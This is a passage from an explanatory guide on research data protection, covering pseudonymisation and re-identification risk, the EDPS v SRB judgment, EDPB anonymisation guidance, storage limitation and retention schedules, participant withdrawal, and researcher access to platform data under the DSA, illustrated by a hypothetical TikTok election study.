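If the TikTok team replaces each name with a code, every row of its file still contains a code, a video number and a date. A friend who exchanges videos with a volunteer already knows part of that volunteer's viewing history, as does anyone who reads the volunteer's public comments, since people normally comment on videos they have opened. Either might be able to use this to work out which code is the volunteer's, and so might TikTok, which has the whole log.

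A few videos can be enough to identify someone's watch history. In an invented example, a friend of one of 400 volunteers remembers three obscure videos the volunteer showed her, each of which appears in one in a hundred watch histories. If people's viewing were independent, the chance that a given other volunteer's history contained all three would be one in a million. Almost certainly, none of the other 399 histories would match, so the friend could find the right one and read the rest of it.

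If the friend doesn't know whether the volunteer took part, she has to consider everyone who might have. In a country with 20 million TikTok users, about 20 others would have seen all three videos, so a match could be someone else. With five videos, the expected number of others falls to 0.002. Real figures would be higher because people with similar tastes see similar videos, but knowing a few more videos would make up for that. The friend doesn't need the codes to find a match, so deleting the list that links them to names would not stop her.

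The team could make the file less identifying, at some cost to the analysis:

| Change | Effect on identification | Cost to the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Give the week instead of the date | Small, since the Netflix attack often worked without dates | No comparison of the days before and after a televised debate |
| Keep 20 random days out of 60 | An attacker must know about three times as many videos | Rare videos, such as false election claims, may disappear |
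| Drop videos that few volunteers received | Removes the most revealing rows, but combinations of popular videos can still be unique | The political share describes only popular videos |
| Keep only daily counts of political and other videos | Outsiders have almost nothing to match, but TikTok does | Nobody can check the labels or apply a different definition of "political" |
| Keep one percentage per volunteer | Very little to match | No trends over time, and others can rerun only the final calculation |
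| Publish only group averages | Usually identifies nobody | No new comparisons between volunteers |

Making the dates less precise would harm this study less than one on how earlier viewing affects later recommendations, which needs the order of the videos. Removing the video numbers reduces the risk of re-identification the most, but other researchers need them more than any other data to check the measurement.

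Even averages can reveal something about one person. Suppose a research team reports that political videos made up exactly 5% of the average feed among 400 volunteers. One volunteer withdraws, and the team reports a corrected average of 4.95% for the remaining 399. Anyone can now calculate that political videos made up 400 × 5 − 399 × 4.95 = 24.95% of that volunteer's feed. Rounding both averages to whole percentages would hide this. Researchers can also add calibrated noise to results (differential privacy) or release artificial records (synthetic data), with some loss of accuracy.

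### EDPS v SRB: personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The university can look up whose history is whose, but a partner that receives only codes cannot. The EU Court of Justice addressed whether the GDPR applies to such a partner in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, sold the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited the shareholders and some creditors, who had lost their investments, to comment on whether they were due compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice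 set the General Court's judgment aside on 4 September 2025.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. A method of identification does not count if the risk is insignificant in practice, for example because the law prohibits the method or it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data are personal depends on who holds them.

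But the SRB still had to inform people about Deloitte. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who had written each comment. What Deloitte could later do with the comments did not affect this duty. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB also applies the Court's reasoning to the GDPR.

### The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation

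The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a consultation draft on 7 July, update regulators' 2014 advice in light of the judgment. They assess, separately for each relevant holder, whether information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an attacker does not have to learn the person's name.

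The draft sets out three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not have revealed.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, the controller must investigate further, because a unique record may still be impossible to connect with anyone. The inference criterion does not prevent researchers from publishing general findings. If the TikTok study finds that older users see more political videos, a reader may guess that an older neighbour does too, but that guess does not rely on data about the neighbour.

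A controller can apply the criteria using the contextual approach, which considers what each person or organisation that might obtain the data could do with them, or the simplified approach, which asks whether anyone at all could identify people. The simplified approach is more cautious than the law requires, but it avoids the risk of overlooking an attacker. The coded watch histories clearly fail under the simplified approach because each history is unique, TikTok holds matching logs, and the histories may reveal political opinions.

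The contextual approach is more generous, but the draft limits its use in several ways. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. Controllers should be cautious about arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. They can normally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a real risk, such as poor security and earlier break-ins. They should also leave a safety margin, because attacks are coming to require fewer resources, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the requirements further. If one person in a file is identifiable, the whole file counts as personal data unless the controller handles the parts separately.

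The first responses to the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation are mixed. *Anonymous to whom?* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, welcomes the help for recipients who cannot identify people. It finds the draft less helpful about processors (organisations that handle data on a controller's behalf) and notes the higher standard of evidence for anyone who relies on a legal prohibition on identifying people or on a recipient's lack of interest in doing so. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes the approach as still cautious but more structured and practical than before. Digidata's newsletter article *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the contextual approach but considers the procedure too burdensome to simplify much in practice.

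That last criticism seems fair for small research teams. To use the contextual approach properly, a team has to list who might obtain its data, including through a leak, and what else each of them might know. A team that cannot do this well is safer treating behavioural records as personal data. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

### A university with the key and a partner without it

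Suppose a partner university asks for the TikTok histories for its own research, and the first university keeps the key that links codes to names. For the first university, the histories remain personal data even if the partner cannot identify anyone from them. It needs a legal basis for sharing them, and after *EDPS v SRB* it must tell volunteers about the recipients when it collects the data. If the partnership begins after collection, the first university would still have to tell volunteers who receives their data in identifiable form under the EDPB's draft research guidelines.

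The partner's position depends first on whose study it is. If the partner only labels videos on the first university's instructions, it is a processor, and the EDPB judges the data from the first university's perspective. If the partner receives the coded histories for this task, they are personal data in its hands too, even if it only ever works on the labels. It can avoid this by receiving a list of video numbers without the codes, which doesn't show who watched what, although the videos themselves still show their creators.

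If the partner runs its own study, whether the data are anonymous depends on the partner's means of identifying people. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without names to an independent research institute, where anonymity is judged from the institute's perspective. But a partner that receives complete watch histories could compare them with public comments or with what its staff know about a volunteer. To treat the histories as anonymous, it would have to show that the chance of identifying someone this way is insignificant. This will be difficult with thousands of videos per person, so the partner should assume that the GDPR applies and find its own legal basis and Article 9 exception.

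The answer may change if the partner receives only daily counts of political and other videos. The counts may be unique to each volunteer, but almost nobody outside TikTok could match them with a person. If the partner keeps them on a secure system and there is no prospect of it passing them to TikTok, they are probably anonymous for the partner. If it intends to post them online, the assessment must include everyone who could download them, including TikTok, which could compare them with its own logs. According to the EDPB, data are also personal for the sender if they are likely to be passed to someone who can identify people from them.

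The consent form should not call the histories "anonymous", because the EDPB's draft uses that word only for data from which nobody can identify the volunteers. The form should also explain that the team cannot remove a person's data from averages it has already anonymised. For the histories themselves, the two universities can agree that a volunteer who withdraws writes to the first university, which looks up the code and asks the partner to delete those rows without revealing the volunteer's name.

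## Storage limitation: how long records may be kept and when they must be deleted

The coded TikTok histories remain personal data, so under the storage limitation principle the university must delete or anonymise them once it no longer needs them.

### Setting the period before the study starts

Under the EDPB's draft research guidelines, a controller must set the storage period before it processes any data. If it cannot give a length of time, it must set criteria instead, such as "three years after the main article appears". It must tell participants the period or the criteria, and it should also tell them about any uncertainty, which is common in studies that follow people for years.

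The storage period can extend past the end of the project. The EDPB accepts storage for as long as the controller needs the data to verify or scrutinise the results, for example during peer review or under scientific retention standards, and mentions reproducibility as another reason to keep data after a project. The TikTok team may therefore keep the histories for some time after publication so that someone can rerun its analysis.

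Checking results justifies keeping only the data needed to do so. Recalculating the share of political videos, for example, does not require the volunteers' email addresses. In one EDPB example, a research institute gets addresses from a public register to invite people to join a survey panel, and after a set time it deletes the data of those who have not responded.

The draft does not specify how long checking should take. In *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026) asked for clearer criteria and suggested considering how long others might reasonably audit or challenge the findings, the need to investigate misconduct, and the conditions set by funders and publishers. They opposed a single fixed period for all fields. These criteria would help the TikTok team, but the team would still have to choose a deletion date and explain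 it, because someone can question a paper twenty years after it appears.

### Keeping data for later projects

Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage if the controller will process the data "solely" for research, archiving in the public interest or statistics. According to the EDPB, this applies even after the controller has achieved its original purpose, whether or not that purpose was research. A platform that keeps viewing logs for its researchers and also uses them to improve its feed therefore cannot rely on this extension.

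The controller should name the future project or, if it cannot yet do so, an area of research, as precisely as for broad consent. The EDPB also expects the future research to be reasonably foreseeable in its field. The controller must explain how it intends to use the data, though it does not need a complete research plan. It must identify which categories of data the later project needs, taking particular care with sensitive ones. It must also regularly review whether it still needs the data, and whether it needs them in their present form.

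Suppose the TikTok team wants to repeat its study at the next national election and compare the results. That project is specific and foreseeable, so it could justify keeping some of the data for four or five years. If the review shows that daily counts of political videos are enough for the comparison, the team should delete the individual rows. A vague purpose such as "future research on social media" would not justify keeping anything. The team also still needs a legal basis for the longer storage, so the volunteers' consent has to cover it.

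A controller that extends a storage period may have to tell people, depending on the length of the extension and what they already know. In an EDPB example, the sponsor of a health study tells participants that it will store their data for seven years after the project, and perhaps longer if it obtains more funding. It later tells them that it will keep the data for another seven years. Controllers should tell people about such changes early enough for them to exercise their rights. A notice would probably not be enough if the consent form had promised deletion on a fixed date, because the participants agreed to that date.

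### The Digi case and working copies

A controller can store its main dataset lawfully and still break the storage limitation rule by forgetting to delete a copy. The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022).

Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. It finished that work but did not delete the database. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" gained access to data on about 322,000 people and reported the flaw to Digi, sending a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, rewarded the hacker, deleted the database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority.

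The authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for keeping the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority also found that failing to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach.

Digi challenged the decision, and the Hungarian court asked the CJEU about purpose limitation and storage limitation. The Court saw a specific link between correcting errors in the subscriber database and providing the service customers had paid for, so making the copy was probably compatible with the original purpose. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

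The principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively, so a copy that satisfies purpose limitation must also satisfy storage limitation. Processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful once the data are no longer necessary. Digi still needed the original records for its customers' contracts, but it needed the copy only while it was testing. It argued that it had left the copy in place afterwards by oversight, which the Court considered irrelevant.

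Research teams make many such copies. In the TikTok study, an assistant may take an extract home to label videos, a programmer may save 5,000 rows to test a script, and the university's backup system may copy everything each night. Each copy has its own purpose and should have its own end date. Sant and colleagues suggest keeping one "analysis-locked" version, the exact data behind the published results, and deleting unnecessary working copies. The judgment did not concern the longer storage allowed for research, but that allowance would not cover a file forgotten on a laptop, since nobody is using it for research.

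### Ten-year rules in research-integrity codes

Codes of research integrity set minimum storage periods so that others can check published work, while the GDPR sets a maximum based on necessity. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, publishes *Guidelines for Safeguarding Good Research Practice* (2025), a code of conduct that represents a consensus among its member organisations. Under *Guideline 17* of the code, researchers generally archive the data behind published findings, normally the raw data, for ten years. The Max Planck Society requires its researchers to store primary data for at least ten years, according to the Max Planck Digital Library's *Do Yourself and Others a Favour*.

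Under the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which Dutch universities and research organisations adopted in 2018, researchers should store raw and processed data for a period that suits their discipline and method. The code does not specify a number of years. Radboud University advises its researchers to keep personal data only as long as needed to answer their research question, prove that the results are valid and meet legal obligations. It also recommends separating administrative data, such as contact and payment details, and deleting them as soon as possible.

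The Dutch approach is closer to the GDPR's because it makes researchers justify the retention period for each study. A German team that follows the ten-year rule also has a good argument, since the EDPB accepts scientific retention standards as a reason for storage. But a funder's code is not a statute, and ten years may be longer than necessary for sensitive records that nobody will check after three. The codes also cover only the data behind published findings, so they do not justify keeping contact lists.

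The German code leaves room for shorter storage because it allows researchers not to archive particular data if they have justifiable reasons and explain them. The risk to participants could be such a reason. The Max Planck rule is harder to reconcile with storage limitation because "at least ten years" has no upper limit, so an institute that follows it must still set one.

### Withdrawal, objection and erasure

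Participants can shorten the time their own records are stored. Sant and colleagues asked the EDPB to distinguish more clearly between four actions a participant might take, because their legal consequences differ.

| What the participant does | When this applies | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the study under research-ethics rules | Any study with voluntary participants | Collection stops, but existing data depend on the legal basis |
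| Withdraws consent under the GDPR | Processing that relies on consent | The controller stops, then deletes or anonymises unless it has another legal basis |
| Objects under Article 21 | Processing based on public interest or legitimate interests | The controller stops unless it has compelling grounds or a public-interest task requires the research |
| Requests erasure under Article 17 | Data no longer needed, consent withdrawn, objection upheld and some other cases | The controller deletes unless an exception applies |

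The research exception in Article 17(3)(d) lets a controller refuse erasure that would probably prevent or seriously impair the research. The EDPB reads this narrowly and expects the controller to assess each request individually. Deleting one person's data from a large dataset will rarely impair the research that seriously. A refusal is easier to justify if the study has few participants and each one matters to the outcome, or if it follows a trend over time and is still in progress. A controller that expects to use the exception should tell participants in advance.

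The EDPB gives an example of a justified refusal to delete data. An institute is studying the development of a piece of open-source software, using a public record of who changed what. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an entry under his old name. The institute refuses because the study has to show accurately who worked on the software and when.

The TikTok team could hardly make a similar argument about one of 400 watch histories. It also relies on consent, and the exception does not provide a new legal basis once a volunteer has withdrawn that consent. In practice, the team will have to delete the history and confirm the deletion to the volunteer. Article 19 also requires the team to tell anyone who received the data, such as a partner university, about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

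A team that relies on a public-interest task has more room to refuse an objection. It must still consider the objector's particular situation, for instance if a relative works on the project and might recognise them.

### What remains of a published result

The published average can stay after a withdrawal, because the team calculated it lawfully and it identifies nobody. Sant and colleagues want the final guidelines to state that researchers do not automatically have to retract findings or recalculate anonymous aggregates. However, anyone who reruns the analysis later will have a smaller dataset.

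If the volunteers who leave resemble those who stay, the effect is small. Suppose m of n volunteers withdraw and the individual percentages of political videos have a standard deviation σ. The average for those who remain will typically differ from the published average by about

σ √(m / (n(n − m)))

With σ at 10 points, as in the sample-size calculation, the typical difference is 0.09 points if 12 of the 400 leave and 0.17 points if 40 leave. Both are well below the sampling error of about 1 point. A second team that got 4.9% when the article reported 5.0% would have no reason to suspect a mistake if it knew some people had withdrawn.

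The people who leave may not be typical, because volunteers whose feeds are full of political videos have more reason to worry about a file that records this. If the 12 who left had an average of 25%, removing them would lower the overall average from 5% to (400 × 5 − 12 × 25) / 388, or about 4.4%. The second team could not tell whether withdrawals or an error had caused the gap.

The team can limit the problem by having someone independent rerun the analysis on the complete data before publication. It can also keep the original results tables and record how many people have since withdrawn. It should not publish a new, precise average after each withdrawal, because that can reveal that person's percentage.

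### The RecSys Challenge 2020

Twitter faced the same conflict when it released data for the RecSys Challenge 2020, a competition linked to the main academic conference on recommender systems. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) describes the task, which was to predict whether a user would like, reply to, retweet or quote a given post. Competitors received about 160 million records from one week, and another 40 million from the following week were used for validation and testing.

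All the posts were public, and Twitter replaced the identifiers with codes, although it acknowledged that people could probably reverse this. It treated what each person had seen as private, so it chose posts from accounts a user followed as examples of posts the user had ignored, whether or not the user had seen them. The dataset was useful for building recommenders but not for finding out what anyone's feed had displayed.

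When a user deleted a post, closed their account or made it private, Twitter removed the corresponding records from the downloadable dataset. Competitors had to delete the same records from their own copies, using a list of identifiers that Twitter promised to supply. The validation and test data changed too. Belli and colleagues recognised that reproducible research needs a shared, static dataset, but gave priority to users' choices.

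The changing data made comparisons between teams less exact, because two teams with identical software could get different scores if they downloaded the data or submitted predictions on different days. The next year's competition had about a billion records and the same deletion rule. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (Belli, Tejani and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that teams that trained on the first day might have an advantage over those that trained on the last.

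Both papers predicted a minor effect because the datasets were so large. The 2021 paper added that teams constantly retrain their models and had to use the latest version of the dataset. Neither paper measured the effect, and even a minor one could matter if the leading teams' scores were close. In 2021 teams submitted their software instead of a file of predictions, which would have let the organisers test every entry on the same records but could not ensure that teams trained on the same data. The problem is bigger for later researchers, who cannot fairly compare a model trained on the reduced dataset with the competition's original scores.

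The deletion rule also depended on trust, since Twitter could not inspect the copies on competitors' computers. A list of deleted records could even show someone who had kept an old copy what users wanted to remove. The rule protected people who deleted their posts, but it did not set a deletion date for everyone else's records, which storage limitation would require.

### How fast shared datasets shrink

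Even without such a rule, shared social-media datasets shrink. Researchers commonly published only the identification numbers of the Twitter posts they had studied. Other researchers who used these numbers to download the posts received only those that still existed. This automatically respected users' deletions, but it also meant they rarely had the complete original dataset.

*A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) measured how many posts were still available from 30 datasets collected between 2012 and 2016, which together contained over 147 million posts. The older a dataset was, the fewer of its posts were still available. The text of the remaining posts was largely representative of the original collection, but other information became less so over time, partly because details such as users' follower counts keep changing. Downloading a dataset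 again might therefore be adequate for a study of vocabulary but not for a study of how far popular accounts spread their messages.

*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) measured how quickly posts disappear by drawing random samples of 100,000 posts from different periods and trying to download them again. Posts disappeared quickly at first and then at about 0.6% a month. If 0.6% of the remaining posts disappeared every month, about 93% would be left after one year, 70% after five and 49% after ten, not counting the faster loss at the start. One fitted curve levelled off at 46%, which surprised the researchers. They warned that their data could not capture events such as a mass departure of users.

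Losses matter most when they are related to what a study measures. Suppose that 7% of the ordinary videos in the TikTok study and 20% of the political ones disappear within a year. If political videos originally made up 5% of the feed, they would make up only 4.3% of the videos that a second team could still watch and label. The second team would find less political content even if the first had made no mistakes.

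The TikTok team can avoid this by keeping its own labels, so that others can repeat the calculation without the videos. To let others check the labels themselves, it could also store copies of some videos. A random sample of about 385 videos is enough to estimate the proportion of wrong labels to within 5 percentage points, and the team would need separate samples of political and other videos. The copies would contain the creators' faces and voices, so the team would need to justify storing them and set an early deletion date.

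### A retention schedule for the TikTok study

The GDPR does not prescribe the periods in this schedule. They are choices that the team could defend.

| Material | What the team needs it for | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of people who declined or did not answer | Invitations and reminders | When recruitment closes |
| Volunteers' contact list | Payment, sending results, announcing changes | Six months after publication, except for those who ask to hear about new studies |
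| Consent forms | Proving that volunteers consented | With the last data that rely on consent |
| Pseudonym key | Finding a volunteer's rows after a withdrawal | With the raw records |
| Raw records: 2.4 million coded rows | Applying other labels or exclusions | Three years after publication, with a yearly review |
| Derived table: daily counts for each volunteer | Rerunning the statistics | Ten years after publication |
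| List of video numbers and labels, without volunteers' codes | Checking what counted as political | Ten years after publication |
| Sample of copied videos | Checking the accuracy of the labels | One year after publication |
| Code | Rerunning or repeating the study | No deletion date, once it contains no personal data |
| Working copies | A single task | When the task ends |

A German team would have to explain why it deletes the raw records after three years instead of ten. It could cite the risk of re-identification and the sensitivity of the histories. The records also become less useful as videos disappear from TikTok, because nobody can relabel a missing video. After deletion, others could still rerun the statistics from the derived table, but they could not test a different definition of "political". If someone had challenged the labels in the meantime, the team could extend the retention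 period at the yearly review and tell the volunteers.

The pseudonym key is the hardest item to set a deletion date for. Destroying it at publication would make the records safer, but the team could then no longer find the rows of a volunteer who withdraws. Under Article 11, a controller that cannot identify someone in its data does not have to fulfil an erasure request unless the person supplies the missing information. The team should therefore give each volunteer their code when they donate, so that anyone who quotes it can still have their counts deleted from the derived table after the key is destroyed. Until then, a data manager outside the research team should hold the key.

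If the team deletes the contact list early, it can no longer ask volunteers for new consent or notify them directly of an extension. A team that expects to repeat the study at the next election should ask at the start which volunteers are willing to be contacted again and keep only their addresses.

The team should check code for personal data before archiving it, because test files and analysis notebooks that display the first rows of a table can include such data by accident. The deletion schedule should also cover backups, where a file deleted from the project folder may survive for months. Since project staff often leave when a grant ends, the schedule should assign each deletion to a permanent post, such as the department's data manager.

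## Platform data under the Digital Services Act

The donated watch histories in the TikTok study come only from people willing to share them, and they do not record why a video appeared. TikTok's own logs should fill both gaps, and since 29 October 2025 researchers have been able to request such logs under Article 40 of the DSA.

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that at least 45 million people, a tenth of the EU's population, use them each month. TikTok is one of about 25. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. Newly designated services have four months to comply with the extra duties, as the EDPB notes, so researchers can use Article 40 for these three only from around the end of 2026.

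### Public and non-public data

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraphs 4 to 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Public videos about an election | The videos that the feed showed to each account |
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without a university post | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country |
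| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | Research on those risks or on measures against them |

For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform, which may give them a searchable library of posts or an interface for automated queries. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (2025) says that paragraph 12 also lets researchers scrape what platforms display.

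Each platform handles its own applications, so researchers' chances of getting access vary. According to a conference report on Snurblog, media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting access to public data. X had turned away researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission replied that the research must concern risks in the EU but the researcher may live elsewhere.

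Public data can show which political videos existed before an election, but not who saw them. The TikTok team needs the second route to find that out. Under this route, a regulator examines the researchers and their project and, if satisfied, orders the platform to provide the data. The DSA calls successful applicants vetted researchers.

### An application for recommendation logs

If the team requested the recommendation logs of a random sample of TikTok accounts in its country, TikTok would draw the sample. The sample would therefore include people who would never donate their data.

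The team must first connect its question to a systemic risk. The DSA's list includes the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on public health, civic debate and elections. The question "How does TikTok choose videos?" is too general. A question such as "Did TikTok's feed show some age groups far more political content than others before the election?" would probably qualify if the team explained how such a difference could affect the vote.

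*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires researchers to use the data solely for the research they were vetted for, which is a stricter purpose limitation than the GDPR's. The GDPR's presumption in favour of reusing data for research therefore does not let the psychologist search the logs for dieting videos. That study would need its own application, although its subject might well count as a risk to public health.

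The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out what an application must contain. The team's answers could look like this:

| Required information | The TikTok team's answer | GDPR principle |
|---|---|---|
| Planned research | Comparing the share of political videos across age groups before a national election | Purpose limitation |
| Data, format and scope | 1,540 random accounts under codes, with age group and, for each video shown, its number, the date and why it appeared | Data minimisation |
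| Time frame | 20 random days from the 60 before the vote | Data minimisation |
| Risks and protective measures | A risk assessment, staff training and a secure processing environment | Security, under Article 5(1)(f) |
| Storage period and destruction plan, where applicable | Deletion three years after publication | Storage limitation |

The earlier sample-size calculation gives 385 accounts for each of the four age groups, or 1,540 in total. At 100 videos a day per account, 20 days of logs come to about 3.1 million rows, compared with 9.2 million for all 60 days.

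The team must also prove its affiliation, declare its independence from commercial interests, disclose its funding and promise to publish its results free of charge.

Under recital 13 of the delegated regulation, the regulator checks whether the researchers could get the data elsewhere. The team already has 400 donated histories, so it must explain why they are not enough. It can point out that few people complete a donation and that TikTok's export does not separate recommended videos from those a friend sent. Unreliable data and unsuitable formats are possible justifications under the recital.

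Researchers who have never seen TikTok's logs will find it hard to describe the data precisely, and Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) criticises the requirement for that reason. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, and researchers may request data they omit. The team could therefore describe the information it needs, such as "any field that records why a video appeared", and explain the purpose of each item. Requesting all the logs would be simpler but would be unlikely to pass the necessity test.

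### Legal bases and the assessment of risks

TikTok and the university each need a legal basis under the GDPR. For TikTok, recital 30 of the delegated regulation treats Article 40(4) as a legal obligation, so TikTok does not need its users' consent. For sensitive data, the recital relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. These grounds cover only the processing necessary to provide the data the regulator has specified, which gives platforms a good reason to insist on precise requests. If TikTok handed over extra fields, it would need another legal basis for them.

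Under recital 15, researchers would rely on a public-interest task or legitimate interests and, for sensitive data, also on either the substantial public interest exception or the research exception. The recital does not mention consent, which the team could not obtain anyway because it would not know who the account holders were. Both exceptions for sensitive data depend on EU or national law. Recital 30 can be read as supplying that law for the platform, but less clearly for the university. The team should therefore look for a national provision that allows research with sensitive data.

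The account holders have less control than the 400 volunteers. They never agreed to take part, and the university cannot contact them individually. It is probably exempt from the duty to inform them, but Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR still requires it to protect their interests, for example by publishing a description of the study.

The regulator also checks that researchers have assessed the risks to the people in the data. Researchers can show this with a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* also recommends one when it is unclear whether the requirement applies. The TikTok team should carry one out because the logs may reveal people's political opinions.

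Its assessment should include the risk that staff recognise someone. For example, they could identify a volunteer who is also in TikTok's sample by matching the logs against the donated histories. If the country has 20 million users, the expected number of such volunteers is 400 × 1,540 / 20,000,000, or about 0.03. A leak is a more serious risk, because people in the logs would be as easy to re-identify as those in the donated histories.

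### From the regulator's check to the end of access

#### The check

TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision. The team can apply to it directly or through the regulator in its own country, which makes a first assessment. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to take the second route because it expects many applications.

The Digital Services Coordinator has 80 working days to decide on a researcher's application for data, but may take longer if it gives reasons. It applies data minimisation when it examines the fields and dates requested, and may consult independent experts or the data protection authority, which remains responsible for enforcing the GDPR. Under the EDPB's final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, of September 2026, the two regulators should consult each other when a case involves both laws. The guidelines have no section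 on Article 40, which covers researchers' access to platform data, so they leave the harder questions about that access open.

#### The reasoned request

If the application succeeds, the regulator sends TikTok a reasoned request specifying the data, how TikTok must provide it, and when access must start and end. Setting an end date applies storage limitation before the researchers see any data.

The regulator may let TikTok send the data to the university, or require a secure processing environment run by the platform or a third party. The environment must give each researcher an individual login, contain only the requested data, keep records of access and have enough computing power for the project. These rules protect the people in the logs, but they also affect the study's independence. If TikTok ran the environment, it might be able to follow the analysis through the access records, so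 a third party would be a better choice for a study that may embarrass the platform.

#### The platform's chance to seek changes

Under Article 40(5) of the DSA, TikTok has 15 days to ask for an amendment on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative that is sufficient for the research. This resembles the "adequate" part of data minimisation, because a smaller dataset is acceptable only if it can still answer the research question.

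Users' privacy is not a separate ground, since the regulator has already considered it. According to Recital 21 of the delegated regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically justify refusal, but may justify stricter conditions of access.

The regulator has another 15 days to decide. If TikTok disagrees, it can ask for mediation within five working days and must pay for it. The regulator can decline. If it takes part, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and mediation may last another 40. If they fail to agree, the regulator's decision stands. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that a platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish law, with short deadlines.

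Without appeals or extensions, the 80 working days, the two 15-day periods and the longest mediation add up to about 33 weeks. TikTok may have deleted some logs by then, as storage limitation requires once it no longer needs them. The delegated regulation does not require platforms to preserve logs while an application is pending. The team should therefore apply months before the election and ask for access soon after the vote.

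#### Access and its end

Once access begins, TikTok must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes to its systems. It may not restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research, or add its own conditions on personal data. Under recital 29, it may not impose archiving, refresh or deletion requirements unless the reasoned request contains them.

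The ban on extra terms matters for reproducibility because TikTok cannot by itself impose a deletion rule like the one in Twitter's RecSys challenges. The regulator could include such a rule in the reasoned request. The university would still have to handle any objections or erasure requests under the GDPR.

Access ends on the date in the reasoned request, and TikTok must notify the regulator within three working days that it has ended. If the logs are in a secure environment, the researchers lose them, including any they need to respond to criticism. The team should therefore ask for an end date that allows for peer review and checking, and justify the extra time as necessary for verification. The regulator can also end access early if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

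### Experience so far

Approval of researchers' applications has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. Nobody had obtained access by then, an official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, though the official thought that guidance and support between researchers were improving the process. Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, which reports a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that researchers had to apply separately for each platform and answer several rounds of questions before regulators would consider approval.

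*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application that also concerned TikTok and an election. Three researchers from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study how paid influencers and live streams had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably provide, and non-public records such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

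The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not proved their status, partly because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They also had not adequately demonstrated their independence, their security measures, their need for the data and time frames, or how they would publish results without exposing personal data. Their data management plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders.

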